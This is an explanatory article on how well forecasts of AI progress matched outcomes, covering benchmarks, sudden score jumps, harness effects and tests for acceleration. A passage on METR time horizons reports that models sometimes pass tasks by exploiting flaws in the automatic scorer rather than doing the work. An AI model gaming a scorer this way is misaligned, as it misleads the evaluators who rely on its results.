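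The respondents' median forecasts were mostly close on five benchmarks. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where a score of 1 matches human experts, they forecast 1.1 and the best AI system reached 1.13. On FrontierMath they forecast 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which uses problems from cybersecurity competitions. Some respondents had assumed that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test.

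Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real Python software. They forecast 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Because o3 had already scored 71.7% when the year began, scores rose by 9 points, just over half the 16 that the forecast implied.

Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions had held the scores down. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only about 84%, and the forecast of 88% may have been unreachable. Some models can still pass a flawed test, for example because they saw the accepted solution in training.

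The accurate forecast for FrontierMath also combined two opposite errors that nearly cancelled out. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 gave a median forecast about 30% below the eventual result, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high.

Respondents could add 80% intervals, but fewer than four in ten gave usable ones. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%, but only 58% did for the companies' revenue.

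The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go up, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. If the three were independent, those odds would imply about a 12% chance of this happening, so it isn't strong evidence of bad forecasting. But the 30% reflected many respondents' mistaken expectation that models would not give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

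### A panel, a scenario and a comparison

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month (LEAP, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 2026). Benjamin Todd joined in August 2025 and has since compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened.

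Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd expected faster progress than most panellists, and forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. It had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and was 94% by September 2026. The 40% and 94% scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems.

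He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, for the end of 2026, but he gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd forecast six hours, which still looks plausible.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also made the common mistake of expecting low scores to rise by equal amounts rather than by equal multiples.

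The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which a foundation offered a million dollars each. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, though formal validation could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

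A few forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI could automate AI research and soon afterwards surpass humans at everything. Todd puts the actual pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, which leaves actual progress about two to five months behind after 18 months. The scenario followed the path its authors thought most likely, but their median forecast was slower because delays can be much longer than speed-ups. A slightly slower pace is therefore compatible with what they believed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the scenario overestimated AI by much more on real research work inside OpenAI and Google.

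Leaders of AI companies were also too optimistic. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be Tearing Through the Business World* (2026) describes two predictions from Anthropic that did not come true on time. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. Its head of information security, Jason Clinton, predicted that AI employees with their own memories and company accounts would begin working in large firms within a year.

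Todd calls the leaders only a little too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. That error is small in calendar time, but at the upper end things took three times as long as predicted. A newer prediction is still open. Sengupta reports in *Anthropic CEO's chilling prediction* that Amodei said in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software engineers do.

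The table brings together the main forecasts. "Too slow" means that AI, or its effects, arrived sooner or went further than forecast.

| Who and when | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 | Too slow |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Beating the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by June 2023 | Too fast |
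| AI researchers, 2022 | Beating top poker players | 2027 | 2019 | Too slow |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too slow |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too fast |
| XPT experts, 2022 | Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2030 | 2025 | Too slow |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Major unsolved mathematics problem | 2054 | 2026, if the proof holds | Too slow |
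| AI Digest readers, for end of 2025 | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | Hardly any |
| AI Digest readers, for end of 2025 | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Hardly any |
| AI Digest readers, for end of 2025 | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| AI Digest readers, for end of 2025 | Cybench | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| AI Digest readers, for end of 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest readers, for end of 2025 | Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
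| AI Digest readers, for end of 2025 | Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Later | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Overall pace | 100% | 70–90% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too slow |
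| Most LEAP forecasters | 80% time horizon of three hours | End of 2026 | April 2026 | Too slow |
| Most LEAP forecasters | Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Too slow |
| LEAP superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too slow |

### Revenue, adoption and jobs

Some forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were too high, and others were too low. Even people who expected unusually fast progress greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. AI Digest readers underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by almost half.

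The forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave respondents too low a starting figure. It put the companies' combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $4.7 billion, based on an old number for OpenAI, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to only double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, while actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents had mostly extrapolated earlier growth, and the growth rate rose.

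The same thing happened in 2026, when *AI 2027* and the superforecasters on LEAP both underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* did so even though it overestimated the speed of AI's overall progress. Todd, however, predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 and thinks this may prove too high.

AI use at work also grew somewhat faster than expected. Most forecasters thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Most correctly predicted no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by autumn 2026. Little change is easy to predict correctly over short periods, though, and doing so doesn't show that those forecasters know when a large effect will come.

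AI Digest readers expected the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem to reach 2%. It rose only from about 0.4% to 0.6%. Some had expected job losses or safety fears to cause a sudden rise in public concern. Clinton also expected AI employees too soon. An AI that answers test questions well may still not be trusted with a company account, and Futurism notes that security failures have held such agents back.

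The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks its survey largely supports this, except on revenue. Customers' spending grew almost fivefold in a year, which would be unlikely if usefulness were really lagging. Epoch AI also suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

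### Are forecasters always too slow?

Most of the errors in the table come from expecting too little progress, but that depends on which questions people asked, so it isn't a reason to raise every forecast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, and by September 2026 four of the five settled ones had failed because progress was too slow. They include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. The one that came true was the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Bold promises attract attention, so a list of famous predictions will contain many that expected too much progress, whereas a forecasting contest on a new benchmark will more often produce forecasts that expected too little.

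This is partly because a record score can rise but never fall. When the best score on MATH was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be too high by at most 5.8 points, but too low by as much as 87.3. Very large errors on a new benchmark will therefore nearly always be underestimates. A good forecaster would still guess too high about half the time, but by amounts too small to be memorable.

Early grading adds to the imbalance, as it did with the 2022 survey. In October 2026 Todd could already count several end-of-year forecasts as too slow because AI had passed them, but he has to wait until January to be sure that any were too fast.

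The errors are also not independent. If forecasts were as likely to be too fast as too slow, five independent errors would all be in the same direction only one time in 16. But ChatGPT reached five milestones at once, and the same surprise, how capable language models had become, also explains much of the error on MMLU and MATH. Later, reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity together. Twenty errors may come from only a handful of unexpected developments. Asking more people doesn't solve this, because they read the same news and often defer to one another.

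Earlier records also contain errors in the other direction. Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that funds much AI safety work, cites an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that had resolved by July 2021. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Anyone who concluded from those questions that forecasters generally expect too much progress would have been wrong about Steinhardt's contest the following year.

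A single failed prediction is even weaker evidence. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions. One, made with 80% confidence, was that AI wouldn't learn that year, without special help, to play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. A Claude model finished Pokémon Red in May, and another finished Pokémon FireRed in June after about 50 hours of play. But predictions made with 80% confidence should fail one time in five. If a forecaster made ten predictions at that level and all of them came true, the forecaster was probably too cautious.

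Steinhardt in 2023 and Todd in 2026 both found that AI experts had done better than superforecasters, although the two comparisons covered different years and mostly different questions. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened before, which works well for elections and wars but may lead them to underestimate progress in a field that changes so quickly. Knowing the subject isn't enough to make experts reliable, though. The researchers in Grace's 2022 survey did badly, while the experts in XPT, who had months to think and incentives to be accurate, did better in the same year. Steinhardt concluded that formal forecasts deserve more trust than the remarks he had heard from researchers in hallways.

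Insiders have another advantage in short-term forecasting. One participant in both Hypermind and XPT skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. Company leaders also see unreleased models, which may partly explain why their forecasts were often only months too early. They also have commercial reasons to promise a lot.

People who extend trends got at least one recent prediction roughly right. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they had long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are now close to the best humans. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced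 that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. The prediction is on course but hasn't yet come true, since this result doesn't show AI overtaking the best forecasters.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmarks slightly worse than those who expected it later, though the difference was small enough to be chance. After o3, many respondents raised their forecasts for FrontierMath too far. Epoch AI's analyst also expected too much, predicting a score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025 and considering even 75% reasonable. The result was 40.7%, but nine months later the best score was 94%.

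## Whether sudden jumps are breaks in the trend

Some of the most surprising AI results were jumps, in which a score rose from near zero to respectable within months. A jump is a break in the trend only if the model's ability leapt. A score can also jump because ability grew steadily until it reached the range the test covers, or because someone changed the test, the software around the model, or the amount of computation the model could use.

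### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose all the tasks on a test are about equally difficult, and let x be a model's ability minus that difficulty. The share of tasks it solves is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−3x))

Now let ability grow by exactly 1 each year.

| Year | x | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 99.8% |

Ability rose by the same amount every year, but someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress stalled for a year, jumped for two years and then stopped.

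The curve can also hide a real jump in ability. If ability rose from −4 to −2 in a single year, twice the usual rate, the score would go from 0.0006% to 0.2%. On a test of a hundred tasks, the models from before and after the jump would probably both solve none.

Converting scores to odds corrects for the shape of the curve. The odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed, so a score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and a score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. In this example, each year of steady progress multiplies the odds by e^3, or about 20, wherever the model is on the curve. Two rises in score are therefore easier to compare by how many times the odds multiplied than by percentage points. The method assumes that the curve has this shape, and it is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where one or two tasks change the odds a lot.

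How steeply a score rises depends on the test. If the tasks range from easy to very hard, models solve them a few at a time and the score rises more gradually.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sudden rises before. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described "emergent abilities", which smaller language models lack and larger ones have. Extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted these abilities. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got almost nothing right, but scores rose sharply at that size.

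In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied that the scoring had created most of these jumps. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for nearly right answers. A five-digit answer counted only if every digit was right, so steady gains on each digit could appear as a sudden rise in correct answers. When the researchers gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

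Later work supports neither side completely. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The same year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto showed that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-curve when plotted against a general measure of capability, and that weaker models' results predict where the rise will come.

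So a threshold can be real and still be predictable from a smoother measure. Predicting it is difficult while every model still scores at chance level, because those scores contain almost no information about how far away the rise is. FrontierMath was roughly in this position in November 2024, when every model scored about 2% or less.

### OpenAI's o3

When OpenAI announced o3 that December, scores jumped on two benchmarks. The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 2% to just over 25%. On ARC-AGI-1, the first of ARC Prize's puzzle tests, o3 scored 75.7%, while GPT-4o had scored 5%.

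The FrontierMath scores were measured under different conditions. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the launch that o3 had exceeded 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning OpenAI let it use unusually large amounts of computation. OpenAI released a different version to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI's test of it gave about 10%, according to *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025). A report carried by BusinessGhana describes the 25% as a likely upper bound from a version with more computing power.

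The public version's 10% is the fairer comparison with the earlier 2%, which came from models that anyone could use. Going from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds by more than five, compared with 16 for going from 2% to 25%. A good part of the jump to 25% therefore came from the conditions, but the public model was still far better than anything before it.

It was also unclear what the score meant. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad recalls being "really freaked out" by the 25%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, was also shocked and expected o3 to win Olympiad gold easily. Early in 2025 OpenAI released a smaller model, o3-mini, and reported that it solved 32% of FrontierMath when it could run code. But as far as the medallist knew, o3-mini could not solve any recent Olympiad problem, and it did somewhat worse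 on high-school competition problems than the medallist had in ninth grade.

The essay's main explanation is that FrontierMath accepts only answers that a program can check, such as a whole number, whereas the Olympiad requires proofs. A model can sometimes calculate the number without finding the idea that a proof would need. By OpenAI's figures, o3-mini also did nearly as well on the problems meant to be challenging (28%) as on the whole set, which suggests that some of them were easier for AI than they looked. Glazer replied that the high-scoring version reasoned for much longer than the public one and often caught its own mistakes, so the author had probably been testing a weaker system. The essay was right that the 25% didn't show Olympiad ability at the time, but an AI system reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard that summer, only months later.

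The conditions mattered at least as much on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the test's public training puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize had not tested a version without the training on these puzzles, so it couldn't tell how much that training had helped.

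ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the version of o3 OpenAI released scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the one tested earlier and had not been trained directly on the puzzles, and that the level of computation used in the earlier test was not available to the public. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the released model scored below 3%.

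GPT-4o's 5% is also a misleading starting point, because other systems did better before o3. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, had scored up to 32%, and one researcher had reached 53% by combining a Claude model with a search program. The odds of success grew ninefold from 5% to 32%, and less than sevenfold from 32% to 75.7%. The second increase was only 2.4-fold if we use the released o3's score of 53%. If odds are a fair measure here, o1 was a bigger step than o3, even though o3 got more attention.

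Reasoning models did break with earlier methods. ARC Prize argued that GPT-4 could not have matched their results with any amount of extra computation. But the improvement was spread over two models and was largest on problems that benefit from long reasoning. It was small on a broad index of capability, where the straight line Ho and colleagues fitted to earlier models' scores only slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

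### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The company keeps its own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests, and its models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year on it. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos about 161. At the earlier rate, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

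Anthropic also fitted two lines to its data, one for the models before a chosen break and a steeper one for those after it. With the break at Opus 4.5, the rate rose 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, so two months at the faster rate equal a little under four at the earlier rate. With the break at Opus 4.6, the rate rose 4.3-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, so two months equal more than eight. The claim that Anthropic made eight months of progress in two comes from this second fit.

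The higher estimate depends almost entirely on the gain between two models, so it is sensitive to the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the gain per month since Opus 4.6 would have been half as large.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about language models, judged Mythos to be close to the ECI trend. Naam used a Claude model to help convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale and got a similar result, though his chart seems to misplace at least one older model. The two sides partly used different indices. A company may do especially well on its own internal tests, which would exaggerate the jump on Anthropic's scale. But that alone doesn't explain why Mythos stood out from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had measured on the same scale.

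The jump may also have been larger in some abilities than in others. According to an analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Mythos made a big jump in exploiting software vulnerabilities, but it was unclear whether it was ahead of the trend in discovering them. An attack usually takes several steps, so a moderate gain at each step could explain the big jump in exploitation.

Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI, but kept the details secret. Mythos also reportedly belongs to a new class of models larger than the Opus series. A larger model can raise capabilities once without making later progress faster. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

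### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Humans can solve all of them. The best AI system scored about 0.5% at release, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

This looks like the clearest jump of the three, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change". But ARC Prize had also tested Claude Opus 5 in July, and that result affects whether Astra's counts as a jump.

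| Date | Best system | Score | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 |

The odds grew about 86-fold in the first four months, or roughly threefold a month. They grew 3.9-fold in the next six weeks, or a little under threefold a month. By this measure, Astra continued a very fast but fairly steady rise.

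Three results from two companies are weak evidence for any curve, and the first is so close to zero that its odds are barely meaningful. The score also depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so it isn't a simple pass rate. The calculation shows only that the score could have risen from 0.5% to 62.7% without a sudden jump in September.

ARC Prize's analysis suggests why scores on these games rise so steeply. Before the release, its staff expected AI systems to need far more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. Instead, they found a nearly on-off pattern, in which a model that understood a game's rules generally played about as efficiently as a human. With one set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. If a model gets almost no marks for games it doesn't understand and almost full marks for those it does, a modest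 improvement in working out rules can raise its score on many games at once.

Developers may also have improved their models on this kind of game once the test was public. That would be a real gain in ability, but narrower than you might infer from the score. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

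### When the measurement changes

A model takes a test through software called a harness, which passes it the questions, returns its actions and controls what it can remember. On the day Astra came out, ARC Prize published results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

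Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The amount of reasoning also mattered, but much less with the adapter. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. The same model's scores on the same games therefore ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness.

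The Standard harness is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapter comes closer to what an OpenAI customer could get. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but 37 points of the published gap came from the change of harness.

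Corrections to a test can have the same effect. Epoch AI's June 2026 correction of FrontierMath fixed 135 problems and removed 12 more. Scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models hardly changed. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by the AI consultancy Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old version of Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, and 72.5% on the new one.

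The consultancy credits most of this rise to the corrections, but they probably don't explain all of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. The old set had 50, so 31 were sound from the start. If GPT-5.5 failed every flawed problem, its 35% on the old set means it solved about 18 of the 31 sound ones, or 57%. If it then solved the repaired problems at the same rate, it would score 57% on the new version too. The remaining 15 points would have to come from something else, such as different test settings or luck on a set of only about 40 problems.

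The flawed problems had also hidden progress. If no model could get credit on the 42% of problems with errors, even a perfect model would have scored only 58%, and its developers might have concluded that progress had stalled.

METR's shortage of long tasks can also hide a jump. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it reported the horizon of an early version of Mythos only as "at least 16 hours". If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had continued to double every four months, it would have reached about 17 hours by April. If Mythos brought eight and a half months of progress, at one doubling every three months, its horizon would be about 87 hours. METR's result is compatible with both, so it doesn't show whether there was a jump.

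How METR treats cheating has an even larger effect. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the automatic scorer instead of doing the work. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted such attempts: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It did not regard any of them as robust. If time horizons had doubled every four months from Opus 4.6, they would have reached about 24 hours by then. Depending on the counting method, Sol was therefore well below that trend, well above it or more than ten times above it. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of at least 24, or about a year and a half of progress at that doubling time.

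### An audit of the evidence

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how much of the public evidence has such problems. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the records did not fit together well enough to do so. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026, with 144 dated events such as releases, test results and corrections. Of the systems, 27 are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through the developer's service, and 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

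Predicting time horizons from training compute requires systems for which both are known, and only seven of the 62 systems in the sample qualified. Costa had compute estimates for all 35 open-weight systems, but none of them had a METR time horizon. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, but 19 of the 27 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. The gap is largest for the newest and strongest models, where a forecaster would most want to know whether a jump came from more compute or from a better method.

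A new version of a test can also make the same progress look larger. Costa compared METR's results for seven models measured on both its original tasks and its 2026 set. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that rate, a tenfold increase on the old scale becomes a 16-fold increase on the new one, so a chart that switched versions partway would show a faster rise even if progress had not sped up. However, METR found the same long-run doubling time with both sets, so the difference between the scales may not apply to the whole range. Seven models are also too few to be sure, since reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31.

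Costa compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and the result depended on the scale used. Across the six models with scores on both tests, scores rose 1.3 times as much on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU in raw percentage points. When scores were converted to the logarithm of the odds, they rose by almost the same amount on both.

Finally, most of the evidence comes from METR, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. Costa calculates that the results are about as diverse as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources. METR's share is probably overstated, because Costa seems to have counted 26 models twice, once for their 50% horizons and once for their 80% horizons. Counting each model once would lower the share to 58%. Even then, if METR's tasks are unusual in some way, most of these results share the same error.

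The audit is a preprint by one person. Costa chose the 62 systems partly for the analysis originally planned, so the percentages describe this sample and not the whole field. AI companies have private records that may be far more complete. Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible, but asks forecasters to state which version of a test they used, how they linked it to earlier versions, and which model, software and computing budget produced each score. Costa also asks them to say how independent their sources are and to decide in advance how they will check the forecast against later results.

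### Testing a claimed jump

Readers can check a reported jump in a similar way, first by seeing whether both models were tested on the same tasks. If the test has changed, the older model has to be retested on the current version. The number of tasks matters too. Digital Applied says that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, clearly leads Tier 4 of FrontierMath with 88%, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 78%. With about 40 problems, those scores have standard errors of roughly five and six points, so the difference of ten points has a standard error of about eight and could easily be due to chance.

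The conditions should also match, including the harness, the amount of reasoning, the number of attempts and any training on the test's published examples. If the developer used a new set-up, the older model should run with it too. The right comparison for Astra's 99.9% would be Sol's score with the same kind of adapter.

A jump that breaks the overall trend should appear on several measures, preferably from different organisations. Epoch AI calculates separate versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering, and the two can differ. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a model that scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Anthropic's models have tended to do better in software than in mathematics. A gain in one field may be real without being a jump in AI as a whole.

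The last check is to wait for the next two models. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, the trend gives 155 for today, and a new model scores 161. The table shows what to expect if later models arrive every four months.

| What happened | Today | In four months | In eight months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outlier, then the old trend | 161 | 160 | 165 |
| A jump, then the old rate | 161 | 166 | 171 |
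| A lasting doubling of the rate | 161 | 171 | 181 |

The next model's score might itself be a few points too high or too low, which is enough to mistake one row for its neighbour. After the second model, the rows are further apart, so an error of that size matters less.

The later models also have to be comparable. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, fell on the old trend line. This is only weak evidence that Mythos was an outlier, because Opus 4.7 belongs to the smaller Opus series and had little time to benefit from whatever had made Mythos better. The next two models of Mythos's size would be a more informative test.

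## Whether progress sped up in 2025 and 2026

It takes a year or two of new models to show whether a trend has become steeper. In 2026, Epoch AI searched public results for a lasting increase in the rate of progress, and METR searched Anthropic's internal records for one.

### Testing for a change of rate

One way to test for acceleration is to fit a straight line and a curve to the early data, then see which better predicts the later data. This is fairer than comparing how closely they fit all the data, because the curve would nearly always fit better even if progress hadn't sped up. A straight line is a curve with no bend, so the curve can fit at least as well, and it will also bend to follow random errors.

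Suppose an index of AI ability stands at 100, 105, 111 and 118 in four successive half-years. The best-fitting straight line passes within half a point of every reading, and the curve 100 + 4.5t + 0.5t², where t is the number of half-years since the first reading, passes through all four. The table shows the line's and the curve's forecasts for the next two readings, along with two possible outcomes.

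| | Fifth reading | Sixth reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast from the line | 123.5 | 129.5 |
| Forecast from the curve | 126 | 135 |
| Outcome if progress is speeding up | 126 | 135 |
| Outcome if progress is steady | 122 | 128 |

The usual summary of such misses is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss. If progress is speeding up, this error is 4.3 points for the line and zero for the curve. If progress is steady, it is 1.5 points for the line and 5.7 for the curve. The first four readings are the same in both cases, so only the later readings can distinguish the two cases.

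### Epoch AI's comparison of curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test of this kind on four measures:

- the ECI, with data going back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizons;
- a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several tests, including FrontierMath;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools.

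For the mathematics index, Epoch AI assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability σ(a × (θ − b)). Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same S-shaped function METR uses for time horizons. Like the ECI, the index puts easy and hard tests on one scale.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure.

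| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One straight line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | A rate that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
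| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that keeps rising, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A rate that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite ability at a finite date |

The time horizons were already on a logarithmic scale, so the straight line means a constant doubling time and the exponential means a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

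Epoch AI first fitted each curve to only the early data, up to January 2024 for time horizons and June 2024 for the ECI. It measured how far the forecasts missed, added one data point, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the series. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on their errors over six months. Because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, it also prepared the data in four ways, and it reached broadly the same conclusions each time.

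Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics had sped up compared with a single line through the data since 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts across these three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

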